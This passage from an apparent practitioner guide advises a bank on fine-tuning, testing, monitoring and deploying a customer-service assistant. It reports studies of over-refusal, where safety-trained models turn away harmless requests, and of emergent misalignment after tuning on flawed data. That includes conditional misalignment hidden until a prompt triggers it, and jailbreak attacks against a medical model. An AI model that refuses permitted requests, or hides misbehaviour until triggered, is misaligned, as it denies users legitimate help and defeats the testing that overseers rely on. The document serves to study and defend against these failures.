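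Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including hallucination, which they defined as a wrong answer compared with a reference. Their score is the increase in the rate of misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model hallucinated on 20% of questions before training, a score of 0.73 would mean that it hallucinated on about 78% afterwards. Here are the averages for five of the eight models over thirteen sets of flawed training data:

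| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. That is encouraging, but the team trained each combination only once, and LoRA adapted the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, which may have limited the training's effect. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on general ability tests, so some of its extra wrong answers may be due to lower ability. Training on hallucinated answers produced an average score of 0.31 across the models, more than twice the score for incorrect financial advice. Training on invented facts can therefore make a model worse in ways unrelated to factual accuracy.

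Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Support transcripts with wrong answers in them

Suppose the bank wants to train on 5,000 old support chats, and 5% of them contain a mistake, such as a wrong fee or a recommended fund. A model that imitated these chats exactly would make similar mistakes in 500 of its 10,000 daily answers.

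Emergent misalignment is less likely at that level. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They warn that these are not safe limits. At 5%, their tests found no misbehaviour, but the feature linked to bad characters was already more active.

They also trained GPT-4o on mistakes people had made naturally, including vulnerable code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the models became incoherent and gave misaligned answers, but among the coherent ones the misalignment rate was below 1%. Honest mistakes by staff therefore seem much less dangerous than deliberately bad advice, although none of this data came from customer service. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested different shares of errors in finance, health and legal data, but they call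 the effect of 10% to 25% errors insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so their paper doesn't settle the question.

A pattern of misconduct is a greater concern for the bank than scattered errors. If a sales team had spent a year hiding the notice period on savings accounts, its chats would contain examples of an assistant deliberately misleading customers. Those examples would be much closer to the data that caused emergent misalignment.

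Staff can estimate how many of the 5,000 chats contain a mistake by reading 200 at random. If ten do, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%, or roughly 140 to 450 chats. Finding them all would mean reading every chat, which would take about 420 hours at five minutes each. Staff may do better to keep only the customers' questions, produce new answers through context distillation, and check those answers.

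### Defences and how well they work

**Mixing in safety examples** means adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 examples reduced the rate of harmful replies from 31.8% to 19.7%, which reversed less than half of the damage. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%). *DataRx* (2026) found that a few good safety examples can help a lot, but that adding more from the same set sometimes made the model less safe, possibly because it learned to recognise only a narrow range of risks.

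In Paramkusham's tests, adding safety data raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered, by 9.6 percentage points on average. His safety data consisted of answers that people had preferred in comparisons, so the model may have seen fewer clear refusals than in the other studies. His legal and finance runs with safety data also used about four times as many professional examples as the runs without it. Whatever the cause, a vendor's statement that it "includes safety data" in tuning isn't evidence that the tuned model is safe.

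Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can also dilute the effect of flawed examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half general chat. Only one, a Qwen3 8B model trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that mixing in harmless data can hide the problem instead of removing it, leaving a model that behaves well until something in the prompt triggers the bad behaviour. Later safety training can have the same result.

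Quick repairs to a misaligned model are hard to trust. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% by training a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code. However, Rao and colleagues found that most of the apparent rapid recovery in their experiments disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

**Training more gently**, by stopping early or lowering the learning rate, has better support. When training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually stop after it had learned most of the task but before broad misalignment appeared. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early worked less well for reckless medical advice, where avoiding broader misalignment meant giving up much of the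 task. Gentle training limits broad misalignment, but the model still learns the flaw in its examples, in this case writing insecure code, and only cleaning the data prevents that.

**Limiting which weights change** with LoRA alone isn't enough to preserve safety training. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA matrices. Some versions of LoRA restrict the update to directions that should not affect safety, but Paramkusham cites evidence that safety and general ability aren't cleanly separable in the weights.

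Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, change a small part of the weights after tuning instead. They compare the original model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and call the difference, *r*, its refusal direction. Their edit changes a layer's output *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *βr*

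where *β* is large when the activity resembles the model's response to harmful requests and should be close to zero otherwise. In an early test, they applied a simpler version of the edit to a medical Llama 2. This tuned model already refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but an automated attack still succeeded 31% of the time. The edit reduced that to 4%, although success in one of the other attack tests rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The method needs access to the weights, so it could help a bank that runs an open-weight model but not one that uses a hosted tuning service.

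**Vendors screen training files** for harmful content. OpenAI was already doing this in 2023, but Qi and colleagues found that its public moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 plainly harmful answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible even then. No such filter can prevent the damage that harmless data can do, because there is nothing to flag. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, though in at least one study the researchers had chosen the examples for that purpose.

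The one defence the bank shouldn't skip is repeating the full safety test after every tuning run. Paramkusham repeated his training with different random seeds and found almost identical losses but much larger differences in safety, so a smooth training curve is a poor guide to refusals. The bank should run the tests both with and without its own system prompt, in case a problem shows up in only one setup. The tests should also include attempts to persuade the model, since the medical Llama 2 would have passed if tested only with plain requests.

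Someone also has to read the answers behind a surprising score. Paramkusham's original scoring software identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe. Some of Llama 3.2's refusals used curly apostrophes, so the software counted them as harmful answers and wrongly reported a collapse in safety.

### When safety examples cause too many refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones that it represents in a similar way. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant how to kill a standing order or how thieves clone cards, and both questions resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after safety training, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B blocked more than 90% of harmful requests but also refused over 20% of harmless ones that sounded toxic. At that rate, the bank's assistant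 would wrongly refuse about 60 of the 300 borderline allowed requests a day in the earlier filter example, in addition to any the filter blocked.

One remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. *STAR-1* (2025) describes adding up to 915 of these to a set of 1,000 safety examples. The models then answered 78.1% of harmless borderline requests, up from 68.9%, but their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A bank might accept that trade-off for questions about cards and payments, but it should check which harmful requests the models handle less safely.

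Changing the wording of the refusals may have fewer drawbacks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each refusal in the training data into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. The stock sentence encouraged models to react to superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. If a customer asks for her ex-husband's balance, the bank's example could begin by explaining that account details are private to the account holder. A second example could show the assistant explaining how to open a joint account with a husband, so the model doesn't learn to refuse every question that mentions one.

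## Checking the finished system and keeping it in order

The bank has to test the complete assistant before release and keep testing it afterwards. The model, system prompt, search index and any filters may each have passed their own tests but still work badly together. For example, a new filter can easily block questions that the tuned model answers well. Independent tests of legal research tools show that a finished product can fall far short of its advertising.

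### Legal research tools sold as reliable

By early 2024 the companies behind the main legal databases were selling AI tools that answered lawyers' questions from retrieved cases and statutes. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools, registering the questions publicly beforehand and marking every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Incomplete answers were refusals and answers without proper citations. The last column follows from the others:

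| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Two of the products had the same hallucination rate, but one had that rate because it seldom gave a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong nearly half the time.

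LexisNexis's promise covered only the linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court decided. The bank's assistant could make the same mistake by linking to the current fee schedule and misquoting it.

Later results are mixed. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer survey tools from the same two companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%, while always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%. A rival tool that some of the researchers had helped to build scored 83%.

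Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is more favourable. It compared three other legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions, and all four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext (2025). Alexi, one of the legal products, was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%, according to a press release on Business Wire. But Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, so the published scores come only from vendors that were willing to release them. The specialist products' small lead over ChatGPT, if they had one, is a poor reason to pay much more for them.

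Buyers can't expect outside researchers to test every product they are considering. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that independent studies of legal AI appear slowly and cover only a few products and tasks. It also describes a study of citation checking in which newer models didn't always hallucinate less than older ones.

### A test the vendor has not seen

The bank should write its own acceptance test and withhold the questions from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the assistant to them, even unintentionally. A hundred sample questions are enough to show the vendor what to expect. The bank should run the remaining questions itself, on exactly the version that customers will use.

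The version matters because published rates depend on the set-up. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the company changed the model's stated hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. It also changed the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the revised figures were its best estimate of the performance available to users, which may well be right. But Astra's advertised improvement over Sol grew from about 66% to 79% within hours, with no change in either model that a customer could have noticed.

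The bank's answer key will contain mistakes too. Afane and colleagues used a key that US government lawyers had spent months compiling. Their own tool seemed to report 181 legal provisions that didn't exist, but when they checked the statutes, they found that 135 were real and the lawyers had missed them. Correcting the key raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They didn't recheck the commercial tools' answers as fully, so those scores may be somewhat low. Before bank staff mark the assistant's answer about a fee as wrong, they should look the fee up again. They should also check some of the answers marked as right, because an answer that matches the key can still be wrong if the key is outdated.

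The test should ask for the same fact in more than one way. Lexis+ AI can survey all the states at once or up to three at a time. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions both ways, and its answers differed on 12. Westlaw AI's answers never differed, but only because it answered "yes" every time, and it was wrong on seven questions. Consistency is worth measuring, but the answers still need to be checked against the documents.

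### The bank's release decision

Suppose the bank has tuned a new version of its assistant and wants to know whether to replace the current one. The bank has 2,000 factual questions drawn at random from what customers ask, 1,000 requests that the rules forbid and 1,000 that they allow. Before anyone sees the results, the compliance department writes down the highest acceptable rate for each kind of failure, so that a disappointing result is harder to explain away.

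The bank should compare each limit with the highest rate that the result makes plausible, at 95% confidence, instead of the observed rate:

| Measure | Limit | Observed | Could be as high as | Passes? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Wrong answers | 3% | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 2.6% | Yes |
| Abstentions | 20% | 240 of 2,000 (12.0%) | 13% | Yes |
| Violations, forbidden requests | 1% | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 1.2% | No |
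| Over-refusals, allowed requests | 3% | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 2.9% | Yes |

The new version fails on violations, even though the observed rate is below the limit. Staff read the six answers that broke a rule and find that five recommend an investment, so the bank adds a check on finished answers to questions about investing. It then has to test the assistant on 1,000 new forbidden requests, because it designed the repair around failures in the first set. If the repaired assistant breaks a rule in two of them, it passes, because its true violation rate is probably below about 0.6%. The bank also has to measure over-refusals again, since the new check may block legitimate answers.

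The factual result looks good overall, but the bank should break it down by subject. Here it deducts 9 points for a wrong answer about loan terms and 3 for any other wrong answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loan terms, current version | 260 | 10 | 130 | 170 |
| Loan terms, new version | 320 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Other questions, current version | 1,180 | 60 | 360 | 1,000 |
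| Other questions, new version | 1,400 | 20 | 180 | 1,340 |

The new version cuts total wrong answers from 70 to 40 but doubles them on loans, where they do the most harm. Ten extra mistakes in 400 questions could be chance, but the bank has no reason to take that risk while the current version still works. It should keep sending loan questions to the current version for as long as the vendor supports it, and release the new version for everything else. Together, the two versions would give 30 wrong answers and 310 abstentions in the test, which is within both limits.

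### Releasing in stages

No test contains everything that customers will type, so the bank should first release the new version to a random 5% of them. At the tested rate, those customers will receive seven or eight wrong answers a day, compared with about 150 a day after a full release. If they ask for a human much more often than the other 95% do, the new version has a problem that the test missed.

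The bank also needs a rule for when to withdraw the new version. Over the first two weeks, staff could read 1,000 of its answers, chosen at random. At the 1.25% error rate it had on questions other than loans, they would expect 12 or 13 wrong ones. Suppose the bank decides beforehand to go back to the current version if they find more than 20. This would happen only about 2% of the time if the true error rate is 1.25%, but about 96% of the time if it is 3%.

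In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company, 74% of businesses had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after launch, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by hallucination or risk to the brand. The rate was higher, at 81%, among companies with the most developed oversight. Those companies may notice more problems, in which case a withdrawal is partly a sign that monitoring works. Sinch sells products in this market, and the survey doesn't show how serious the failures were.

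### Reading live conversations

Complaints are a poor measure of hallucination because customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain. If the assistant gives 150 wrong answers a day and one in fifty affected customers reports the error, the bank will receive only three complaints a day.

This problem affects a widely repeated figure from the vendor ChatSee. In its report *The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*, summarised by Forkast, hallucination accounts for less than 10% of more than 10,000 failures observed between 2023 and 2026. The figure is a share of the failures somebody noticed, not a hallucination rate, and it probably undercounts hallucinations. The report's other main finding is more useful to the bank. Breakdowns in resolving a problem or passing it on made up 31.1% of the failures, and customers notice when a promised handover never happens.

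To find the errors that nobody reports, staff have to read a random sample of conversations. OpenAI has published results from real use of this kind. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these figures for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
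| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Each answer contained about six to eight correct claims, so a modest error rate per claim can leave errors in a fifth of the answers. The bank should count the answers that contain an error, because one wrong fee is enough to mislead a customer.

Conversations that users have flagged should be counted separately. They help show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they contain far more errors than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, discusses hallucinations and user-flagged cases in separate sections. The reported fall in GPT-6.1 Terra's factual errors, from 53.6% to 16.7%, also needs careful reading. Even the lower figure is well above the 2025 rates for GPT-5 on live traffic, so the questions were probably much harder than average.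 The fall is evidence of progress on such questions, but a bank can't use 16.7% to predict how often its customers will get a wrong answer.

A random sample of conversations catches few violations because they are rare. If 300 of the bank's 10,000 daily questions are forbidden requests and the assistant breaks a rule in 0.2% of those 300, there will be a violation about every other day. Staff who read 50 random conversations a day would find one roughly once a year. If they read 50 of the 300 forbidden requests, they would find one about every ten days. The bank should do both, since the software that picks out forbidden requests will miss some.

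### Keeping a log and testing again

In Sinch's survey, 16% of the withdrawals followed a failure the company couldn't diagnose. A good log makes undiagnosed failures much less likely. For each failure, the bank should record the question, the answer, the passages the search returned, the filter results, and the versions of the model, prompt, rules and documents in use at the time. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, also recommends logs, version control, validation checks and a clear route to an accountable person who can override the system. The log will hold personal data, so the bank also has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps it.

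Staff should turn every failure into a test question, with the customer's details removed. Once they have fixed the assistant so that it passes, the question no longer helps to estimate how often the assistant fails. The bank therefore needs a growing set of questions from old failures, which the assistant should always pass, and a separate set of unseen questions, which the bank uses only for release decisions and regularly replaces.

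How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A company rule | Requests that involve the rule, alone and combined with others, and allowed requests close to it |
| A fee or product document | Questions whose answers have changed, including whether the search still finds the old document |
| The system prompt or a filter | All the compliance tests and a sample of factual questions |
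| The base model, or any new tuning | Everything, including the general safety tests |

Old documents are easy to overlook. If someone adds the new savings rate but leaves last year's leaflet in the search index, the assistant may receive both and quote either. A vendor can also change a model without changing its name, so the bank should ask for a fixed version where it can get one. To detect changes, the bank can run the same 200 questions every night. If the assistant usually gets three wrong and one night gets twelve wrong, something has changed, even if the bank didn't make the change.

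### What courts and regulators hold a company to

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow this and refused to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which a tribunal in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission". In its February 2024 decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't settle whether proof of careful training and testing would have helped.

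Such efforts helped the defendants in two later cases, both against developers of general chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. It found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. In a ruling made public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim from a man whom a chatbot had misinformed about a college. The court held that the chatbot's promise to compensate him if it was wrong didn't bind the company, and that the company had taken reasonable care by displaying warnings and using retrieval to improve accuracy.

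The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, went the other way in September 2025, ordering xAI to stop spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of injunction, so careful training would not have been a defence.

The bank would probably find it harder than OpenAI did to rely on warnings. A customer who asks the bank about its own fees has good reason to believe the answer, and the bank is the one party certain to know the correct one. According to VinciWorks' *AI in the dock*, the United States has no federal statute on AI liability, and judges there are adapting the law of negligence, fraud and product liability. Where liability depends on negligence, the bank's test results, limits and log would be evidence of care, but none of these decisions suggests that a company can avoid responsibility for what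 its model tells customers by tuning or filtering it.

Staff who use an assistant internally are responsible for what they do with its answers, such as copying a wrong loan term into a letter. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI fabricated. Most involve people representing themselves, but judges have also punished lawyers who filed invented cases.

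Financial regulators mostly apply their existing rules to language models. If the bank is British, the Financial Conduct Authority requires its communications to be fair, clear and not misleading, whether a person or a model writes them. The regulator's Consumer Duty also requires firms to test communications where appropriate and to monitor how customers fare. An acceptance test and a sample of live conversations would help the bank do this. Recommending particular investments to a customer is a regulated activity that needs permission, so breaking the bank's rule on investment advice could also break the law.

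The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. The *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. An assistant that only explains published loan terms is unlikely to count as high-risk. If the bank later lets it help decide who gets a loan, the December 2027 date will apply, and the bank will need far more demanding tests and records than those described here.
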